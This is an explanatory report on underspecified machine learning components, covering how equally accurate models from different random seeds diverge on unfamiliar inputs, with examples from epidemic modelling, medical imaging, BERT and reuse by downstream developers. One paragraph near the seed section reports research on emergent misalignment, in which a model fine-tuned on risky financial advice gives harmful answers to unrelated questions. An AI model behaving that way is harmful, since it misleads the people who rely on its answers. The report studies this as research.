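# Underspecified machine learning components and the failures that follow when others reuse them

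## What it means to specify a learned component

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or another sentence. Few people use a model on its own. A spam filter is part of a mail program, and a speech recogniser is part of a phone. The chatbot on a shop's website usually combines a large language model, which produces text in reply to text, with a prompt, the standing instructions that come before the customer's messages. In this report, a component is a trained model, or a model together with its prompt, that a larger system calls.

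The producer of a component is the person or organisation that trains or publishes it. A downstream developer is someone who builds a system on a component made by others. The two often don't know each other, and the producer may never learn what became of the component. Reuse saves a great deal of work, but it also means that the downstream developer depends on behaviour that someone else chose. A component is underspecified when everything that fixes or describes it (its training, its instructions, its documentation) still permits several behaviours that differ in ways its user cares about.

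Producers check their models as part of the training pipeline, the full procedure that turns data into a validated model. They nearly always use a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data, train on the rest, and count how often the finished model gets the unseen part right. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) points out the usually unstated assumption that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. A model that finds cancer in one hospital's scans may do much worse in a second hospital with different equipment and patients, so a held-out score from the first is weak evidence about the second.

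A specification is a statement that lets a reader determine which outputs are acceptable for a given input. It can be a formula or a paragraph of documentation. Kästner compares two short examples. The first, for a function that computes tax deductions, cites the relevant part of the United States tax code and requires a positive income figure. Another programmer can rely on that function without seeing its code. The second, for a speech recogniser, reads in full: "Return the text spoken within the audio file." This makes the purpose clear but leaves open whether the transcript should include every "um" or a word the speaker starts and abandons, and how many mistakes per page are too many.

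### Taxes and captions

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, base their account of the problem on a similar contrast. Their conventional example is a tax calculator with three parts, which calculate income, calculate deductions and write the return. Each part's output is either right or wrong. A single wrong figure for a valid input is a bug, and nobody would accept the program because it was correct for 98 percent of its users. If the deductions are wrong because the income part supplied a bad number, the income part is at fault, and anyone who has the rules can establish that.

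On the other side they put an image captioner, a system from a machine learning competition that takes a photograph and returns a sentence about it. The competitors had example photographs with good captions. They had no rule for what makes a caption good, so human judges rated the results, and judges can disagree. One of the captions reads "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." A judge who wanted to hear about the street might mark it down, another might object to a bus that sits, and no document exists that would settle the matter. (The captioner also has three parts, and when a caption is bad it can be impossible to say which of them is at fault.)

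Kästner and his co-authors argue that people turn to machine learning precisely because they have no specification, so the lack of one is not due to carelessness. If somebody could write down the rules for a good caption, a programmer could implement them without training a model.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives two reasons why nobody can write full specifications for some tasks. First, some tasks are too complex. A fully formal specification is a program that checks whether other programs do the task, and the paper reports a conjecture that for many tasks no such checker would fit in a million lines of code. Second, people disagree about what some tasks require. Users of a social network do not agree on which posts a moderator should remove, and many could not state their own preference precisely. Effort can reduce the first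 difficulty, but the second needs somebody with the standing to decide. The paper therefore proposes specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution fixes how a country makes its laws without fixing the laws themselves.

Lacking a description of the task is also a separate problem from lacking a way to check the result. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) call the description of what a task should accomplish its statement specification, and the means of verifying a result its solution specification. For "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation serves as both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it back in. For the captioner, the description is vague and the only check is to ask people.

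Learned components are much less well specified than ordinary software, but the difference is one of degree. Kästner, Kang and Apel concede that working engineers almost never see the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. Most of what they have is informal prose, much of which covers only part of a program's behaviour and omits side effects or memory use, and some specifications were never written down. A learned component comes with a general goal, examples that amount to a partial specification, and occasionally a requirement that someone can state exactly, such as a fairness condition. But conventional engineers can, at least in principle, produce a specification on demand. When two of them disagree about an output, they can work out what it should have been and then either assign blame or renegotiate, which the captioner's makers mostly cannot do.

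### Four ways to lose a complaint

An invented example helps distinguish underspecification from related problems. A shopping site trains a classifier on its product reviews, labelling those with four or five stars positive and those with one or two negative, and leaving out those with three. On held-out reviews, the classifier agrees with the stars 92 percent of the time. The site uses it to estimate how much shoppers like each product from reviews without stars, and publishes it with a one-line description, "Predicts whether a text is positive or negative." A developer at a broadband company downloads it to sort customer mail. Negative messages go to the complaints desk, which answers within a day, and positive ones go to a general queue. A customer writes, "My router arrived without a power cable. Could you please send one?" The classifier labels this positive, and the message sits in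 the general queue for two weeks.

The classifier may be **underspecified**. Nearly all product reviews express an opinion, so the training data contained almost nothing like this message, which reports a fault without expressing any feeling. If the site retrained the classifier from a different random starting point, it might score 92 percent again but give the message the opposite label. Nothing in the data, the rule about stars or the one-line description establishes which label is intended.

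The goal may instead have been **misspecified**. Suppose the developer had written, "Send every message that expresses negative feeling to the complaints desk", and the classifier did exactly that. The cable message expresses no negative feeling, so the classifier sent it where the stated goal required, but that goal was wrong. In Kästner's example from conventional programming, a function returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar and passes all its tests, but is useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew one. In engineering, verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking either of them against the customer's need. A misspecified component can pass verification and still fail validation. In practice, misspecification is not always easy to distinguish from ambiguity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests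 changing "pedestrian" to "person" in one specification to match the real intent, and adds in a footnote that one might simply call the original invalid.

A third possibility is that the classifier is **unreliable**. Here the goal is right and clear ("flag any message that reports a missing, broken or late item") and the training data contain hundreds of such messages, but the classifier still misses one in twelve. Testing it on held-out messages from the company's mail would show the error rate, and more data or a better model might lower it.

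Finally, the limit may be **undisclosed**. The shopping site had noticed that its classifier nearly always labels texts containing "please" as positive, and recorded this in an internal report, but published the classifier without disclosing it. To the broadband developer, this looks the same as underspecification, because none of the information available to them determines how the classifier will label a polite complaint. However, the shopping site knows the answer, and the developer could have got it by emailing them.

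A single lost message is not enough to tell which of these happened, and more than one may have. The distinction matters because fixing one problem does not fix the others. A sentiment classifier with a better score on reviews could leave the cable message as undetermined as before, and if the goal was misspecified, it would only misfile polite complaints more consistently.

Research on social media supports the distinction between negative sentiment and complaint. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (2019) follows linguists in treating the two as distinct. An insult can be very negative without being a complaint, because it gives no sign that anyone has failed to meet an expectation. In *An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms* (2020), the best sentiment model tried on tweets about transport reached an F1 score of 0.63, and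 a simple word-count model did better. (F1 combines the share of complaints found with the share of flagged tweets that were complaints; 1 is perfect.) *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media* (2022) reports that sentiment scores predicted the strength of a complaint fairly well, though a model trained on complaints did better. A sentiment classifier is therefore a passable substitute for a complaint classifier, and a developer who tries it on twenty messages may well see nothing wrong. These studies establish that the tasks differ, but they did not measure how far equally good sentiment models disagree about complaints, as a direct test of underspecification would need to do.

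Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a sentiment classifier that anyone can download, provides a real example of disclosure. It classifies 91.3 percent of its evaluation sentences correctly. In its model card, the short document in which a producer states a model's uses, results and limits, Hugging Face warns about sentences of the form "This film was filmed in" followed by a country. The classifier gives a probability of 0.89 that the sentence is positive when the country is France, but only 0.08 when it is Afghanistan. A developer who reads the card can test for this before using the classifier to sort mail from customers abroad, but the warning doesn't help developers who skip the card. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that skipping is normal, because products spread when people can use them without reading anything, and that this ease of use also leads people to use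 them for unsuitable purposes.

### Specified enough for whom?

The shopping site has had no problems with the classifier. It needs estimates that track the stars over thousands of reviews, and the held-out test checks something close to that. If two training runs produce classifiers that disagree about polite requests for power cables, the site has no reason to prefer either. The broadband company has a requirement that the site never had. A requirement is one thing the output must do or avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. The same classifier is therefore specified well enough for the site but underspecified for the broadband company.

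Whether a component is underspecified therefore depends on its use. When Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled requirements for their prompt experiments in *What Prompts Don't Say*, they had no fixed set to draw on for any task, because developers and applications have different priorities. Neither the component's producer nor the downstream developer can easily complete the specification alone. The producer would have to foresee every use, and the developer seldom knows enough about the training to tell which behaviours it determined.

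Leaving a component's behavior partly open is often harmless. The equation x³ − x = 0 has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1, and if a program can use any of them, a component that may return any of the three is not underspecified for that program. The same is true of some mistakes. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) explained to its survey participants that equally accurate models can err on different inputs, which matters little for telling cats from dogs but much more when the predictions directly affect people. In medicine, for example, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that clinics typically deploy one model without considering equally valid ones that would give the same patient a different prediction. Researchers call the existence of such models multiplicity, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi,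 2025) identifies benefits as well as risks in it.

Sometimes a task is left open on purpose. A person who asks a language model for a metaphor about time does not want the one correct metaphor. Some researchers complain that language models offer too little variety on such requests, a problem they call the "artificial hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence and found that, contrary to the original report, the metaphors do not collapse into two clusters. They left open whether the hivemind exists. The dispute presupposes that variety is desirable here. Stoica and colleagues call the freedom to pose vague tasks one of the main strengths of language models, but also blame it for some of the models' worst failures.

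A developer may be indifferent between two behaviours and still need the component to stick to one. Yang and colleagues make this point about applications built on language models, whose users form expectations from what they have already seen. For example, a travel assistant that mentions the weather on Monday and omits it on Tuesday can annoy people who would have accepted either behaviour if it were consistent.

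### Where the gap can lie

The first place is the training pipeline. Training examples define much of what a learned component should do, as a written specification does for other components, so the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats the dataset as part of the specification and requires it to be complete and consistent like any other part. The shopping site's dataset was adequate for reviews but lacked polite complaints. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal definition, under which a pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on the held-out test.

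Instructions can also specify a learned component. If the broadband company had used a language model with the prompt "Is this message positive or negative?", the training data would have been different and vastly larger, but the prompt still wouldn't have settled how to classify the cable message. Stoica et al. give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, and gets the flight time from Italy to France. The model could have asked which cities the user meant, or stated its assumptions along with the answer so the user could correct them, but a component running unattended inside a larger program often has nobody to ask.

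The third place is what the producer passes on: a name, a line of description, a test score, possibly a model card. The shopping site's staff know that they left three-star reviews out of the training data, but the broadband developer sees only "positive or negative" and cannot tell that lukewarm texts were excluded. Suppose the site retrains the classifier with a few thousand polite fault reports, all labelled negative, and publishes the new version under the same one-line description. The pipeline then determines how the classifier handles the cable message, but the next developer to download it still cannot tell what it will do with such a message.

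## Training procedures that leave behaviour undetermined

If the shopping site retrained its classifier with a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, the classifier might still score 92 percent but give the opposite answer to the cable message. The seed sets the model's initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order in which it receives the training examples. If the site trains several versions and publishes whichever one finished last, that choice determines, without anyone at either company knowing, how the broadband company will sort its mail.

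D'Amour and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, give this situation a formal description. A pipeline returns a predictor f, a function from inputs to labels, out of a class F of functions that the model could represent. It looks for low risk, which is the expected loss on data from the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

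Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the correct label is Y. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and the held-out test estimates it. F* is the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. The pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of F*.

When a training pipeline can produce many predictors with equivalent held-out risk, this does no harm if they behave alike wherever people use them. Often, though, they respond differently to inputs unlike the training data. If the pipeline checks only held-out risk, then the seed, the order of the data or even the hardware determines which predictor it produces. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, informally describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners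 have in mind and those their pipeline enforces.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The paper's simplest example involves no neural network. Epidemiologists often forecast with the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the daily transmission rate, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with these equations and then estimated β and D from its early infection counts. The model was therefore exactly right, and only the values of β and D were unknown.

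The early counts determine only the difference β − 1/D, not β and D separately. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). In either case, 100 infections become about 740 after ten days.

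The peaks are very different. Infections stop growing when dI/dt = 0, which happens when the susceptible share S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). To find how many people are infected at that moment, write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares and divide the second equation by the first:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(βD·s)

Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where s = 1 and i is practically 0, gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Substituting s = 1/(βD) gives the peak:

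peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

The first pair gives βD = 3 and a peak of 1 − (1 + 1.099)/3 = 0.30. The second gives βD = 1.4 and a peak of 1 − (1 + 0.336)/1.4 = 0.045. In a city of a million people, about 300,000 would be infected at the peak under the first pair and about 45,000 under the second. A hospital planner would want to know which peak to expect, but when 1,000 people are infected the growth rates are still 0.1996 and 0.1975, too close to tell apart from real case counts. At 10,000 infected, they are 0.195 and 0.174.

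In the experiment, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start. Fitting the same counts more carefully would not have helped. Epidemiologists address this with other data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet, which constrain β.

Neural networks are open to the same problem because they usually have more adjustable weights than training examples, like one equation with two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that two versions with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on ordinary test data. But for each version, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged.

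### Defects that every copy shares

Many models fail in new settings for a different reason, called structural failure. Models get the best held-out scores by relying on a feature that no longer predicts the outcome when they are put to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink in a photograph predicted cancer, and it may have carried information the doctors had that was not otherwise in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on held-out photographs. But when a clinic uses the classifier to help make the diagnosis, doctors have not yet marked the lesion.

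Retraining a model with different random seeds helps to distinguish structural failure from underspecification. If lesion classifiers fail structurally because they rely on ink in the training images, ten models trained from ten seeds should all depend on the ink and all do badly without it. If the ten models instead perform similarly on held-out data but differently in the clinic, the training data allowed both good and bad behaviour, and the seed determined which one each model learned.

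Structural defects and underspecification also have different remedies. Removing a structural defect requires changing the data or accepting a lower held-out score. With underspecification, a producer can in principle add the missing requirement without lowering held-out performance, because some member of F* already meets it. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary case in which they retrained, with different seeds, a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The seed affected how strongly the predictions depended on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered. When they altered both, two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out records.

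### Retraining to find out

Nobody can list the members of F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled a few. They trained several models with the same pipeline, varying something that should not matter (usually the random seed), and confirmed that the held-out scores nearly matched. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check one required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. They looked for variation in stress-test scores that was large relative to the variation in held-out scores, was not predicted by the held-out scores, and came from systematic differences between the models. This procedure probably understates the problem, because varying the seed reaches only part of F*, and developers also choose learning rates, batch sizes and many other settings for convenience.

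The models in these experiments are now old and small. In the first experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They also took one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 separate times. They then stress-tested the models on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial corruption and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

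| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

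For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy across models is more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicts its accuracy on pixelated ones. All fifty models fell from about 76 percent accuracy to somewhere near 20. The spread around 20 is evidence of underspecification, but the drop is not, because every model shares it. The spread is too wide to come from the choice of test images, because independent errors on 50,000 photographs would produce a standard deviation below 0.2 percentage points.

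The medical experiments were smaller, with ten models each. In the first, the models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in their random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. Their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and smaller test sets give noisier scores, but that noise alone would rarely produce so large a difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models estimated the probability of disease about equally accurately on the four familiar cameras, but their accuracy clearly differed on the new one. The second experiment, which tested skin-condition models across skin types, was much less conclusive. Sampling noise could explain the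 variation for three of the four skin types tested this way, and the fourth gave p = 0.03.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that developers commonly fine-tuned for their own tasks, from scratch with five random seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, giving 100 models. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. As a stress test, they compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating when "a man" replaced "a woman", and repeated this for many professions. They measured how closely the difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession. The models' held-out ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, held-out accuracy stayed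 between 96.0 and 96.5 percent while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

The genetic experiment used polygenic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from a weighted sum of many genetic variants. The trait here was the pressure inside the eye. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and keep one from each. Which one they keep hardly affects accuracy in the population they started from. The experiment compared 1,000 scores built from different selections, using mainly British data from the UK Biobank. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed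 as non-British. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was just 0.135. A standard method for choosing the variants did slightly better than random selection on the British participants, but no better on the non-British participants.

### What a shared checkpoint settles

Downstream developers seldom train a large model from scratch. They usually download a checkpoint and fine-tune it. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can still behave differently, as happened with both the thirty BiT models and the ten retinal models.

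The producer's seed also matters. BERT models for pronouns that came from the same original training run tended to have similar gender correlations, weaker or stronger than those of models from other runs, even after twenty separate fine-tunings. The five original BERT models also differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of stereotypes, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard, which had different designs and training data. A developer who picked a model from that leaderboard would have been choosing partly on the basis of differences between seeds.

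D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, not to a design or a learning algorithm. If a producer tests a checkpoint and a developer uses the same weights unchanged, the result still applies. If the developer fine-tunes the weights, somebody has to run the test again. Two companies that fine-tune the same checkpoint on the same data can't rely on each other's results either.

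In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change can make two training runs diverge. They removed all randomness from training, copied a partly trained network, altered the copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, with a region of worse performance on the straight line between their final weights. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which is encouraging for reuse, but stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. The paper compares weights, loss and internal activity, so it does not show how far the outputs would differ on a task that a user cares about. The results do suggest that fixing the seed is a poor remedy, because it lets a producer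 rebuild the same model, but the next small change to the data or the code may lead to a different one.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had described much of this before. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts, Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for what researchers now also call multiplicity. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model whose loss L is within a chosen tolerance ε of a reference model f₀, usually the best one found:

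{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

F* is in effect a Rashomon set without a stated tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge the connection and describe their contribution as showing how such sets arise in ordinary practice.

A small Rashomon set can result from erratic training, so it doesn't show that the pipeline has determined the models' behaviour. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared the effects of varying the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. In several cases, varying the initial weights gave the widest range of accuracies, so fewer models fell within the tolerance and the set was smaller. On easy tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, nearly every trained network belonged to the set.

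Much of this research concerns explanations. Fisher and colleagues, who formalised the Rashomon set, showed that a feature's importance varies considerably between models in the set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member, and that another training run could have produced an equally good model that works differently inside.

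When such models give the same patient conflicting diagnoses, researchers speak more narrowly of predictive multiplicity. It can occur on ordinary held-out data, without any new camera or new population. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* measured it on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, the researchers fine-tuned 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, only two were distinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. (Some of the test sets were small, so large gaps could pass as chance. In one ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 points.)

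The fifty models failed to agree unanimously on between 1.2 percent of images, for blood cells with one design, and 50 percent, for breast ultrasound with another. One dissenting model was enough to break unanimity, so not all of these diagnoses were close to evenly split, but some patients' diagnoses do depend on the seed. Better accuracy reduced the disagreement. A larger network raised average accuracy on ultrasound images from 84.7 to 89.1 percent, and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and agreement barely changed.

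The same paper explains why error and disagreement go together. For networks that meet a calibration condition, two independently trained copies disagree about as often as each is wrong. By that rule, two of the shopping site's classifiers, each wrong on 8 percent of reviews, would disagree on roughly 8 percent.

### How much of the variation is luck?

When two seeds give different scores, one model may be better, or it may have been lucky with the particular test questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that on standard image tasks the difference is nearly all luck. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest training length, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Jordan then split the test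 set in half, and the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

A formula separates the luck from the rest. Suppose that a fraction eₖ of training runs get photograph k wrong, and that a run's error on one photograph has no bearing on its errors on others. A run's score then behaves like the average of n biased coin flips, and its variance is

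(1/n²) Σ eₖ(1 − eₖ)

Subtracting this from the observed variance and multiplying the remainder by n/(n − 1) estimates the variance in the models' accuracy on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the estimate for the whole distribution was about 0.033 points. For ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points.

For calibrated networks with two classes, the variance in test accuracy due to luck is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. If the shopping site's classifier has an 8 percent error rate and is tested on 2,000 reviews, the variance is 0.08/4,000 = 0.00002, a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. One version of the classifier could easily score 91.5 percent and the next 92.5 with no difference in quality.

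This weakens D'Amour and colleagues' argument less than it may appear to, because the argument requires the models to be equally good on held-out data. Their own tests had found that ordinary ImageNet scores varied by about as much as random errors would produce. The argument also requires real variation on unfamiliar inputs, and Jordan found that too. On ImageNet-Sketch, whose images differ sharply from the training photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. That is still modest. In a batch of fifty models, one would expect to find a pair more than a point apart.

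Fine-tuning can be far less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but differences in model quality alone accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points and model quality alone accounted for 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from some models being better than others. A developer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the best score therefore gains little with the smaller model, but has good reason to do it with the larger one.

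Networks that are equally good on average can also give different answers for the same input. About 36 percent of Jordan's fully trained networks classified one CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, and about 61 percent classified another correctly. The stable average is little help to anyone who depends on the answer for one such input.

### Seeds and language models since 2025

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two models gave different answers to about 5 percent of the questions. On a harder task about word meanings, they differed on 21 percent. On film-review sentiment, the task closest to the shopping site's, they differed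 on about 2 percent. (Not every figure in the paper is usable. For one paraphrase task it gives an average accuracy of 90 percent but has pairs of models both right on only 52 percent of items, which is arithmetically impossible.)

The BoolQ and sentiment models disagreed less than half as often as they erred, well below the rate the calibration rule predicts for independent networks. This is probably because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share many of their mistakes. If so, agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between models with separate origins. The models were also tested on held-out questions of a familiar kind, so the 2 percent figure for sentiment does not show how much such models would differ on a broadband company's mail.

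van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, went back a stage and compared whole pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was consistent between seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size that had shown spikes in their training loss. The individual answers matched only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and models that get many questions wrong have more room to disagree, so stronger ones may well agree more.

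Gender bias scores also varied between the PolyPythias runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias benchmarks are too small and unreliable for this to mean much. The same doubt applies to the BERT results on gender, which rest on a limited set of sentence templates, but some evidence suggests that those results are meaningful. When D'Amour and colleagues looked for the main pattern in how twenty fine-tuned models disagreed, its extremes consisted largely of stereotyped pairings, such as "man" with "nurse" and "woman" with "mechanic".

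In a more recent experiment, a training pipeline determined one behaviour but left another undetermined. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated the training with three seeds. In every prompt, they asked the model to put its answer on a final line in a set format.

| Seed | Average score | Answers missing the requested line |
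|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

All three models reasoned in Greek and at similar length. The middle run is bad, and an ordinary test would have caught it. The other two are closer to true underspecification, because their scores are almost identical but one omits the requested line about three times as often as the other. A developer whose program reads that line would quickly notice the difference. With only three runs, the size of the effect is very uncertain, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos stress. Their 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of the score is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

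They estimate that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error of their benchmark. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found the two were similar in size, and in Jordan's image models the real variation between runs was a small fraction of the sampling error. No general rule for discounting seed differences fits all three cases, so each pipeline needs its own repeated runs.

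Evidence on the other side comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If that outcome were underspecified, some training runs should learn the narrow examples equally well and stay harmless elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for such runs by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules. They found none that was clearly better behaved at an equal or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they evaluated on more questions. This looks more like structural failure, in which the data and the starting model lead to similar behaviour in every run. But the search covered one model and one dataset and varied only the learning-rate schedule, so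 a harmless solution could exist that other changes to training would reach.

Direct evidence is scarce for the largest models because retraining them with different seeds is so expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes comparisons across several seeds as rare even for fine-tuning, and uses only three. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated pre-training at large scale as unaffordable and instead proposes measuring how much a model's scores fluctuate between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a small difference between two benchmark scores is meaningful, but a poor substitute for retraining when studying underspecification, because all those checkpoints come from the same seed and may share behaviours specific to it.

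## Systems assembled from components without specifications

A developer who has chosen one of several equally accurate models usually has to connect it to other programs, and often to other models. In ordinary software, specifications make this manageable. In the tax calculator that Kästner and colleagues describe, the programmer who writes the deductions part needs to know what the income part guarantees, but not how it works. If every part returns the correct output for any valid input, the finished tax return is correct. If the return is wrong, someone can find the faulty part and repair it. The repair should not make the returns worse, though it may expose an existing bug elsewhere.

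The argument that learned components undermine all this runs as follows:

1. Engineers can build, judge and repair parts separately if each part has a specification.
2. Most learned components have none, since nobody can write down the rules for their tasks.
3. Developers therefore measure how often a model's outputs are good enough on a sample of inputs, and expect some of them to be bad.
4. Success rates for the parts do not determine a success rate for the whole system.
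5. So developers cannot work out from the parts how the system will behave, which part to blame for a bad result, or whether a better part will make a better system.

The accuracy of a system can't be calculated from the accuracy rates of its models alone. Suppose a system gives a good result only when both of its models do, and each is right 90 percent of the time. The system is right 90 percent of the time if the models fail on the same inputs, but only 80 percent if they fail on different ones. Baidu's Apollo self-driving software contains 18 models. In a chain of 18, each right 99 percent of the time, the system could be right anywhere from 82 to 99 percent of the time. This range assumes that each model still receives inputs like those its developers tested it on, which may not hold when another model produces them. The system can also do better than the range suggests if a later model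 makes up for an earlier one's mistakes.

Developers can avoid the difficulty by training a single model for the whole task, as some entrants in the captioning competition did. Others divide the task anyway, either to build in what they know about its structure or to reuse an existing model.

### A blender on a cake

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines one captioning system from that competition in detail. First, a visual detector takes a photograph and returns words for what may be in it, each with a confidence score. It chooses them from the 1,000 most common words in the training captions. An early kind of statistical language model then uses these words to generate the 500 most likely captions, without access to the photograph. Finally, a ranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

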